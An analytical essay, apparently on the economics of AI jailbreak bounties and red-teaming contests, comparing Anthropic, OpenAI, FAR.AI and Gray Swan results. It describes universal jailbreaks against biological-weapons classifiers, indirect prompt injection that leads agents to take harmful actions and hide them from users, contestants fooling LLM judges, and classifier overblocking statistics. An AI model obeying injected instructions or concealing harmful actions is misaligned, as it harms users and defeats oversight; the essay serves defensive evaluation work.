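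The participants now had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the table, a universal attack is one that gets answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
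| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production system may well be the hardest to break, but one find against five is weak evidence for it because the counts are so small. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and by chance would turn up one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time.

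Anthropic also changed the contest between rounds. For the last two systems, it raised the top prize to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each answer at least three-quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants now had less reason to finish and report an attack that answered six questions, though it would have counted as high-risk. Anthropic also made the task easier by giving participants practice questions with the grading criteria. It stopped issuing credits for model use, partly because some people had misused them.

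A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Participants sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding one, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A crowd can send many queries and still lack the skills, tools or motivation to keep going.

Anthropic ran further bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11, 2026, while also building an automated replacement for the bounties. An earlier version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of developing a red-teaming method that would outperform the bounty's hundreds of participants combined, because Anthropic might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can imitate. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached this goal. Its system worked on the bounty's eight questions against three generations of classifiers.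 It outperformed the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

Automation has lowered the cost c in the searcher's decision rule here, as it did for curl. If the comparison was based on how detailed the answers were, though, the prize rule may account for part of the margin, because people had little reason to improve an entry that already passed. And since the automated system worked on the bounty's own questions, Anthropic can't infer from its success whether the classifiers have other kinds of weaknesses.

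### The case for paying for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's main concern is someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a weapon. According to the safeguards report, such a person would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues add that the answers would have to be reliable, because a novice cannot check them, and detailed enough to act on. A universal jailbreak supplies all of this, but one that works on a single question leaves the rest unanswered.

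Sharma and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simple model. A project has N steps, each with a chance q of success, so the chance of completing it is

q^N

They assume that q is 0.95 with an unguarded model's help and 0.5 with half the detail. They suppose that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps, as the best participant in 2024 did, and half the detail on the rest. The average q is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing a 50-step project falls from 7.7% to about 1 in 470,000.

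The result depends heavily on N. For a project of three steps, the chance falls only from 86% to 46%. An expert who needs help with only a few steps is in much the same position, and could get most of the benefit from a partial jailbreak. In the model, a failed step ends the project, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real person could often recover by asking further questions. The safeguards report says that Anthropic's protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, which it considers less likely.

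Attackers can also combine partial jailbreaks. Two of the four winning teams in the public contest used several jailbreaks to get detailed answers to all eight questions. In Anthropic's favour, each additional answer took a lot of work. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the judge. At three hours per answer, a project with 40 questions would take 120 hours, and a real attacker would have no judge to confirm which answers were good enough.

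Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the goal Anthropic set in the 2024 test, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The results partly support this objection. Only four reports had a jailbreak that worked on the hardest question, while more than 30 had one that worked on the easiest, so the classifiers protected some subjects much better than others. Anthropic learned this from partial jailbreaks, which participants would have had little reason to report if the bounty had paid only for answers to all ten questions.

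The HackerOne programmes paid for partial jailbreaks, though Anthropic later cut the amounts. The public contest paid nothing for passing only seven of the eight levels. Anthropic's argument that a universal jailbreak does the most harm in a long project justifies paying the most for one. It is a weaker reason to pay nothing for partial jailbreaks, because a developer also needs to know which subjects its classifier guards badly. OpenAI's biology bounty also concentrates its money on universal jailbreaks, while some other contests reward variety.

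The prize rule also affected how far people pushed each jailbreak. The safeguards report shows that on six of the public contest's eight questions, winning answers scored an average of at most 0.2 points above the pass mark. On the fifth question, for example, the pass mark was 5, winning answers averaged 5.1, and an unguarded model averaged 8.6. Anthropic thinks this is largely because contestants moved on once they passed. The jailbreaks may therefore be able to extract more than the contest recorded, and the later bonus for detailed answers gave people a reason to test this.

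Jailbreak contests can't find some failures. Anthropic exempts certain vetted customers from the classifiers, and bounty hunters don't test whether it has vetted them well. A larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's own risk report, that the company's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Bounty participants attack a system whose classifiers are switched on, so a jailbreak bounty could not have revealed this gap.

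### Wrongful blocks earn nothing

In all of these rounds, Anthropic offered money for missed harms and none for wrongful blocks, so nobody could have won a bounty against a classifier that blocked every message. The 2024 prototype did overblock, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, someone who sent three ordinary requests had an 82% chance of at least one refusal.

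This makes the prototype's record harder to interpret. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the prototype in two months, whereas participants in the later bounty found four for the system with separate input and output classifiers, which refused only 0.073% of traffic. The later bounty offered more money and used different questions, so the refusal rate may not fully explain the difference in results. Sharma and colleagues also built an improved version of the prototype that refused about 1.74% of traffic, and it blocked a larger share of the attacks that participants had sent to the original. But the new version had an advantage, because participants had designed those attacks to defeat the original.

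Anthropic measured wrongful blocks by sampling instead. Before choosing a threshold, Sharma and colleagues set limits on refusals for two public datasets, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and OR-Bench (harmless questions that resemble harmful ones). For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The researchers then measured refusals on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.05% for the production system comes from a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025.

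Randomly sampling user traffic works better for finding harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks than harmful ones it misses, because ordinary users send many harmless requests and hardly any carefully built jailbreaks. A developer who wants to see such a jailbreak has to get somebody to build it.

A classifier that blocks little traffic on average can still block one group of users often. The first published classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic, but by 3.4 points on 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, of which Claude itself already refused 3.6%. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues think that classifying such specialised text takes more subject knowledge than the classifier had, and they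 found that larger classifiers made fewer of these errors.

Wrongful blocks that cluster in one subject are also a weakness. Researchers found this cluster because they happened to have a set of difficult chemistry questions. To find the others, they would need a similar set for every other specialism, which outsiders could supply if they had a reason to. A bounty for wrongful blocks made no sense for the prototype, because anyone could have claimed it after a few messages. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a person sending ordinary requests would need about 2,000 of them on average to get one refusal, so a bounty would favour chemists and biologists who know which harmless questions sound dangerous.

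## OpenAI's biology bounty and the cost of breaking a safeguard

OpenAI has run bounties on its models' biology safeguards since July 2025. Like Anthropic, it pays the most for a universal jailbreak, but it has disclosed much less about its bounties. For most of them, only the rules and the size of the prize are public. Some security economists have argued that an unclaimed prize is by itself evidence that a system is expensive to break.

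### The programme's terms

The first round covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes and number of questions.

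The April 2026 round was narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. OpenAI no longer listed the $10,000 prize, though it could still choose to pay smaller sums for partial wins. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a continuing private programme and doubled the main prize.

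| Announced | Model | Questions | One prompt for all questions | Several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not stated | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

In every round, people had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI vetted them. Those it accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

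In the four announcements, OpenAI gave no results and did not report how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. GPT-5's safeguards had serious weaknesses around the time of its bounty. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, announced in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in them and had worked with OpenAI to reduce the risk. It did not say whether it had reported them through the bounty.

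### What an unclaimed prize implies

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a product's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Anyone can find an upper bound on this cost by buying a working exploit. If a tester sells one for $1,000, a criminal could have paid the same, so the cost to break is at most $1,000.

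A lower bound on the cost to break takes more work to establish. The developer offers a reward for every distinct flaw, fixes each reported flaw, and waits until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by doing so, so if nobody does, the cost to break is at least as high as the reward. Schechter's precedent was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used in its encryption.

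*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) illustrates the idea with an imaginary company that offers $250 for a security flaw and raises the reward until somebody claims it. After 32 days without a report, the reward has reached $1,018, and the company advertises this figure to its customers. (The paper gives the rate of increase as $1 a day, but its sums use $1 an hour.) The figure is approximate because searchers also consider risk and the trouble of making a claim.

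The searcher's decision rule leads to the same bound. Leaving reputation aside, a search is worthwhile when

R > c / p

The right-hand side is the average cost of one success. Suppose a specialist would spend 100 hours on OpenAI's questions, values an hour at $150, and has an even chance of succeeding. An attempt costs $15,000, so a success costs $30,000 on average, and the specialist would try for a $50,000 prize but not a $25,000 one. If the $50,000 prize goes unclaimed for a long time, probably nobody has such good odds, and a break probably costs more than $50,000.

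OpenAI came close to running this experiment. The doubled prize also applied to GPT-5.5, and that round's other terms stayed the same, so the same task paid twice as much for 18 days in July 2026. If someone had won only after the increase, that would have suggested a cost between $25,000 and $50,000, but outsiders could have drawn that conclusion only if OpenAI had published the dates of any wins.

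### When the inference fails

A prize can go unclaimed because too few people tried. If the specialist in the example is the only entrant, there is a 50% chance that nobody wins, even though a break costs well under $50,000 on average. More entrants would reduce that chance, but paying only the first finder discourages them from entering. With two such specialists, each has an expected payoff of $18,750. A third would lower it to $14,583, less than the cost of an attempt, so only two enter and the prize still has a 25% chance of going unclaimed.

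Schechter's scheme avoids much of this problem by paying for every distinct flaw. Through April 2026, OpenAI's terms promised the main prize only to the first winner, and the July announcement doesn't specify whether later winners are paid. Vetting further reduces the number of participants. Ozment wanted a user who found a flaw by chance to be able to claim the reward without registering, but OpenAI pays only people it has already accepted.

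Secrecy also weakens the inference. Ozment recommended publicly crediting finders, under a pseudonym if they wished, because reputation attracts searchers whom money alone would not. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement removes most of that benefit, so S in the decision rule is close to zero. Because of the agreement, the public also cannot tell whether a prize is unclaimed or OpenAI has paid it quietly.

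Ozment accepted that a developer would not hear about flaws that were worth more on the black market than the reward, or flaws that their finders preferred to exploit. The model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* also includes hackers who attack a company because its bounty is too low. This is a serious limitation for biology safeguards, because a person who wants to build a weapon is unlikely to give up the plan for $50,000. An unclaimed prize is therefore better evidence about people who search for money than about people who want to build a weapon.

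Other lawful work can also draw people away from a bounty. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws in its software. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Wang and colleagues found that experienced searchers in Google's bounty program moved towards targets whose rewards had risen, so some people who could break a biology safeguard may now prefer to look for software flaws. The biology prize would then go unclaimed for longer even though the safeguard had not improved.

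The bound applies only to the task OpenAI set. Using several prompts, as two winning teams did in Anthropic's public contest, could cost much less. OpenAI has offered no fixed reward for that approach since it dropped the $10,000 prize.

The number of questions also affects the difficulty. If a prompt has a 70% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it works on all ten 2.8% of the time and on all five 16.8% of the time. Unless the five questions in 2026 were harder, the same $25,000 was offered for an easier task than in 2025, at least in this respect.

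### FAR.AI's direct measurement

FAR.AI measured the cost of breaking safeguards by attacking them and recording what it spent. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

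The researchers combined techniques from a pool of 67, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Each candidate first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. Candidates that passed both rounds were tested on all 72, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

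| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | In 500 expert candidates | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For the two models that broke, the cost is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For the two that held, Timm and colleagues had to estimate a minimum. When none of n random candidates works, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 candidates that is 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. The minimum therefore depends partly on how much testing FAR.AI did. Another 1,000 failures would roughly double it without any change to the safeguards.

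Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs just one universal jailbreak and stops there. Apart from a correction for near-duplicates, it is

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, then runs only the promising ones on the remaining 95 of the 103 needed to confirm that they are reliable. Suppose 10% look promising, one candidate in 50 is universal, and each attempt costs $0.20. The average candidate needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, so testing 50 candidates costs 0.20 × 50 × 17.5 = $175. An attacker who skips the quick test pays 0.20 × 50 × 103 = $1,030.

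In the domains where the models broke, this method put the cost of breaking them at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the quick test, Gemini's cost rose to between $1,900 and $6,200. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini by every method, but the claim that both broke for under $300 relies on the simple average.

All these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the cost of building them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the figures are not market prices. FAR.AI checked that answers were relevant and detailed but not that they were correct, and it left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. A determined expert might therefore break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with an attack that FAR.AI did not try.

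The leaderboard is less informative about biology, the subject of OpenAI's bounty. None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in that area, so FAR.AI's results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected there than Grok 4.5.

Errors by the judge further weaken the biology result. FAR.AI used a language model to grade the answers, and a human check of a sample found that it had missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of successes regardless of the attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% mark. The misses can't be that uniform, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3. But the judge could easily have rejected some universal jailbreaks that worked.

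Even so, FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than an unclaimed prize would be, because FAR.AI published how many attempts it made and how it graded them. OpenAI could make its prize much more useful by publishing the number of entrants and the hours they spent.

### Automated search for weaknesses that pay little

FAR.AI's random search needed no expert to choose each attack, and searches like it could make small rewards worth pursuing. In the earlier example of the decision rule, a weakness that would bring $200 worth of reputation had an expected payoff of $10, far below the $600 cost of looking for it. An automated search could cost less than $10. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which reports 400 attacks by AI models on a deliberately vulnerable piece of software, puts the cost of a run at $0.30 to $0.60. Ten runs would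 cost at most $6, so the search would be worthwhile if together they had the same 5% chance of success.

However, automation also makes it cheaper to search for the weaknesses that pay well. If $6 of automated search has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 prize, its expected payoff is $50, five times that of the unpaid weakness. A searcher with a limited budget would pursue the prize until the chance fell to 1 in 5,000. Cheaper attempts may therefore lead people to search harder for well-paid weaknesses before they look for others, unless they cannot enter the bounty or don't care about the money.

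Studies of AI red teaming suggest that automation helps, but they don't measure its effect on coverage well. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) is based on records from Crucible, a set of AI hacking challenges. Attempts at a challenge succeeded 69.5% of the time when they used any automation, compared with 47.6% when they were manual. Fully automated attempts succeeded most often, at 76.9%. However, only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have already been more skilled or have chosen challenges that suited automation.

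Comparing the number of attempts doesn't settle the matter either, because automated methods often make many more, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out. The paper adds that open contests attract many inexperienced people, so the average human entrant is a poor standard for comparison.

The model most likely to win a prize may not be the best one for finding the full range of weaknesses. In the 400-run study, Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but 98 of GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs took different paths. A developer who wants to know every way in would learn more from GPT-4o-mini, though someone after a single prize would probably choose Gemini Flash-Lite because it succeeds more often. Both are small, old models, and they were attacking software, so the trade-off may differ for today's models and for safety classifiers.

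FAR.AI's results give some reason to doubt that human experts find different weaknesses from a random search. Its expert found many more universal jailbreaks, but the expert and random candidates succeeded most often on the same combinations of domain and vulnerable model. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. But the expert and the random search chose from the same 67 techniques and worked on the same requests, so neither could have revealed a weakness outside them.

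Automated search also needs an automated judge, which someone has to build. FAR.AI prepared a grading guide for each of its 360 requests and had people label 600 answers to check the grades. This work comes before the first automated attempt, and an organisation is more likely to fund it in areas that already seem dangerous. FAR.AI concentrated on severe harms, including the two areas where it thinks developers have put most effort into safeguards. Tools that write their own test cases could reduce this work. The system in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) produced test cases with wider coverage without human curation.

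Many weaknesses in areas without prizes are already quick to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in tests, the UK AI Security Institute took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. If such weaknesses take minutes to find, search time can't be what keeps them out of a developer's records. Finders need a reason to report them, and the developer needs time to deal with the reports.

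OpenAI has raised its rewards for software flaws, and its engineers already use its models to find flaws and test repairs. It also plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). The sprint will probably focus on software too, since the plan accompanied the increase in software bounties.

Two of the new incentives that Pogorelec describes would also suit bounties on AI evaluators. OpenAI pays a bonus for high-quality reports, such as those with a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which should save reviewers time if AI tools multiply the number of reports. It also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features, which would draw searchers to features that few people have tested. A similar campaign could pay for reports of a kind of missed harm that the biology prize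 doesn't cover.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty already rewards some problems outside ordinary software security, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions at scale. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that it pays up to $7,500. To break even, a person who spends $600 searching needs an 8% chance of winning that sum, while an automated search that costs $6 needs a 0.08% chance.

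## The Gray Swan Arena competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs public contests in which people compete for prizes by making AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or editing code. The contests test the agent's own refusals, not separate safety classifiers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of one contest asked vendors to switch off any outside filters they normally ran. The results are therefore better evidence about searchers than about classifiers, but they are the best published data on how AI red-teamers spread their effort.

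Gray Swan says its first contest, in September and October 2024, drew 631 participants and paid $40,000. Two later contests led to research papers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The second was a three-week contest in indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an agent reads while working for someone else. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its reply to the user.

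| | Spring 2025 challenge | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Prize money per participant was about $86 in both contests. The searcher's decision rule predicts something like this, because people should keep joining until their expected share of the prize money no longer makes taking part worthwhile. It could also be a coincidence, since the two contests differed in length and difficulty, and the figure for the 2024 contest was $63.

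### What the spring 2025 challenge rewarded

In one scenario, the agent played a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and participants had to get it to reveal information about someone other than the current user. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants could not choose a target for its fame. It also banned automated tools, so the attempts were manual.

The rules page, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divides the prize pool as follows.

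| Prize | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most successes, with speed breaking ties | $86,000 |
| Shares in proportion to each person's successes | $45,000 |
| First to beat a model in every scenario of a weekly round ($300 each) | $25,800 |
| Most wrongful blocks reported | $10,000 |
| Newcomers' first successes | $5,000 |

A success counted only once for each combination of participant, model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, each participant had 968 combinations to try. This encouraged people to attempt many models and scenarios, but gave them no reason to look for a second way to beat the same combination, or to invent a new method where an old one still worked.

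Gray Swan (2025) reported that the top five participants each finished with 924 successes. Since 924 is 21 × 44, they had probably beaten 21 models in each of 44 scenarios, and the score would be the same however many methods they used. Their total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, and the person in fourth place earned the most. The overall leaderboard prizes for these five differed by at most $1,000, so most of the gap must have come from the other prizes. Several of those favoured speed, which gave participants good reason to try familiar methods first.

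Only 161 people won any money, about 8% of the participants. The top ten took $53,712 between them, or 31% of the pool.

The limit of one success per combination seems to have pushed people towards the harder models. Once a participant had beaten Llama 3.3 70B, the easiest model, in a scenario, beating it there again earned nothing, so the remaining rewards were on the harder models. Llama took about 15 attempts per success, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the hardest, took about 68. If every success had paid, people following the decision rule would have spent most of their time on Llama. Participants instead made 110,089 attempts on the Claude model and 76,228 on Llama.

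Unlike Anthropic's bounties, which paid only for missed harms, the competition also offered prizes for wrongful blocks. The twenty people who reported the largest number of harmless requests that agents refused could win $500 each. Each person's reports had to be meaningfully different from one another, even across models and scenarios, which the main prizes didn't require. Gray Swan's announcement of the results doesn't give the number of wrongful blocks that people found.

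A high place on the leaderboard could be worth far more than the prize to someone who wanted a job at Gray Swan or the UK AI Security Institute, which sponsored the contest. The top ten were offered fast-tracked job interviews at both. Gray Swan (2025) reports that by June 2025 it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among Arena participants.

### A small group of searchers

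In the indirect prompt injection contest, the top 50 users accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. That is an average of about 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for the other 414 people.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding up the results. The inverse gives an effective number of participants:

n_eff = 1 / Σ s_i²

where s_i is person i's share of the successes. If all 464 people had contributed equally, n_eff would be 464. With 88% of successes coming from 50 people, it is at most about 64, and any inequality within the two groups lowers it further. The contest therefore depended on far fewer people than its participation figure suggests, much as curl's bounty depended on one prolific finder.

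The less active participants had about 1,000 successes, 12% of the total, and even someone with a single success could have found a method that the top 50 all missed. The activity figures don't show whether this happened, because they count attempts and successes without recording the methods used.

Dziemian and colleagues searched for near-identical entries, which provides some evidence on methods. They converted the text of each successful entry into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then linked any two entries whose lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. They found five linked groups that worked in at least three scenarios.

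One person wrote all 63 entries in the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Each of the next three families by number of scenarios also came from one person and worked in five to eight scenarios. The fifth family worked in only three scenarios and had nine contributors.

The entries that worked most widely were therefore the ones that only one person had written. Without the author of the largest family, the contest might have missed a weakness that affected half its scenarios. But someone else might also have found it, since the similarity test groups entries by their text and would not connect two people who exploited the same weakness in different words.

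The researchers also used language models to sort the attempts into 27 broad strategies, with each attempt using four on average. The most common strategy appeared in about 51% of attempts, and the three rarest appeared in less than 1% each. Attempts using the most common strategy succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the most successful strategy, which appeared in only 5% of attempts. The difference is small, so participants had little to gain by switching, but the crowd seems to have explored some kinds of attack much more thoroughly than others.

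The most successful strategies also depended on the agent's job. The contest had 18 scenarios with general tools, 15 with coding and 8 in which the agent operated a computer screen. Only one strategy made the researchers' top three in more than one of these settings. Searchers who tested only coding agents would have reached different conclusions about which strategies work.

### Why successes kept rising

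For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and Dziemian (2026) describes "no sign of a plateau" in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Software bounties produce fewer finds over time, partly because searchers leave. Counting successes per attempt removes that effect.

Reusing one method can also produce a steady rise in successes. A method that works in 3% of attempts will produce about 30 successes after 1,000 attempts and 300 after 10,000, all by exploiting the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, so an entry with one extra comma counted as new.

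The data show some signs of such reuse. Successes against several of the weaker models rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and the researchers think people may have discovered effective methods and begun to reapply them at that point. The second main round also added new scenarios, where existing methods could succeed again. The steady rise is good evidence that the models stayed vulnerable for the whole contest, but it doesn't establish that people kept finding new weaknesses.

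It is unclear how much repetition inflated the total. The five families contain 117 entries, at most about 4% of the 2,679 successes that the researchers selected for further tests. This figure probably understates the repetition, since it leaves out groups confined to one or two scenarios, as well as reworded versions of the same idea.

An experiment with automated tools suggests that the distinction matters for repairs. *PIPETTE* (2026) compares two tools that generate prompt injections (results summarised in Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). One tool found 7,132 successful attacks against a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tested both versions on 40 tasks with kinds of attack that neither had seen. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 tasks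 and the version trained on the smaller one failed in 11.

With only 40 tasks, that difference could be partly chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the tools reusing a few techniques in different words. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. The Arena removes exact duplicates, which is an even weaker check. People may reuse methods less than these tools do, so the experiment gives a reason to distrust raw counts but doesn't measure repetition in the Arena.

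### Strong and weak models

The models differed widely in how many scenarios they withstood. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds. DeepSeek V3.1, which can't process images, failed in all 29 it could attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37. All three models are now old, but the pattern is useful for interpreting later contests.

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the other 24 scenarios, but it may still have been vulnerable there. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or 324 per scenario on average. By the rule FAR.AI used in its leaderboard, no successes in 324 attempts means only that the true success rate is probably below 0.9%. At a rate of 0.9%, an agent that reads thousands of messages a day could still fail regularly.

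However, chance alone is unlikely to explain why the model never failed in so many scenarios. It failed about 60 times in total. If those failures had fallen at random across 37 equally difficult scenarios, about 7 scenarios would have had none. The failures were evidently clustered, because some scenarios were much harder or drew few attempts, or because people returned to a scenario where they had already succeeded.

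To test whether attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran the 2,679 selected successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If models differed only in how well they resist attacks, an attack that beat the most resistant model would beat all the others. The transfer results are close to this pattern, but even the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often failed on other models. That could mean that the models also have separate weaknesses. It could also be due to chance, because many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so some of the contest's successes were one-off errors rather than weaknesses.

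Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have selected for attacks that transfer well. But the spring challenge produced a similar pattern with different models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

A developer that wants to protect a strong model therefore learns little from many successful attacks on weak ones. A prize that pays equally for every success encourages those attacks because they are easier. But searching weak models still helps the people who run them, and a method that fails on today's strongest model may work on a smaller one that a company chooses because it is cheap. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the contest, treats transfer and coverage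 of the enormous range of possible attacks as unsolved problems.

### The judge as a target

In the spring challenge, a computer program, a panel of three language models or both decided whether an entry succeeded. The program checked for definite events, such as the agent changing the wrong customer's record. For less definite questions, the panel read the conversation and decided by majority vote. People whose entries failed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times each day, and after that could ask the UK AI Security Institute for a human ruling.

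As in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, a participant can get paid by fooling the judge instead of the system under test. A weakness in the judge may be more valuable than one in an agent because the same judge grades entries against every model. Let b be the share of entries that truly succeed, t the chance that the judge passes a true success, and f the chance that it passes a false one. The share of passed entries that are false is then

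(1 − b)f / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of entries that truly succeed and 0.5% of those that fail. If 6.5% of entries against a weak model truly succeed, about 7% of the entries the judge passes are failures. If 1.5% truly succeed against a strong model, that share rises to about 27%. The same judge therefore distorts the results more for strong models, and searchers gain more by exploiting its errors against those models because honest successes are rarer.

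Participants exploited the judges. The researchers manually examined some of the passing entries and found several that met the letter of the criteria but not their purpose. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to avoid French, and a participant got credit for a word that is nearly the same in French and English, repeated until the answer was long enough. Another scenario required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but some participants misled it into thinking the price was fair, which is a different failure from the one the organisers wanted to measure. In other scenarios, participants broke the rules by supplying the forbidden content themselves in disguise, and the judge did not detect it.

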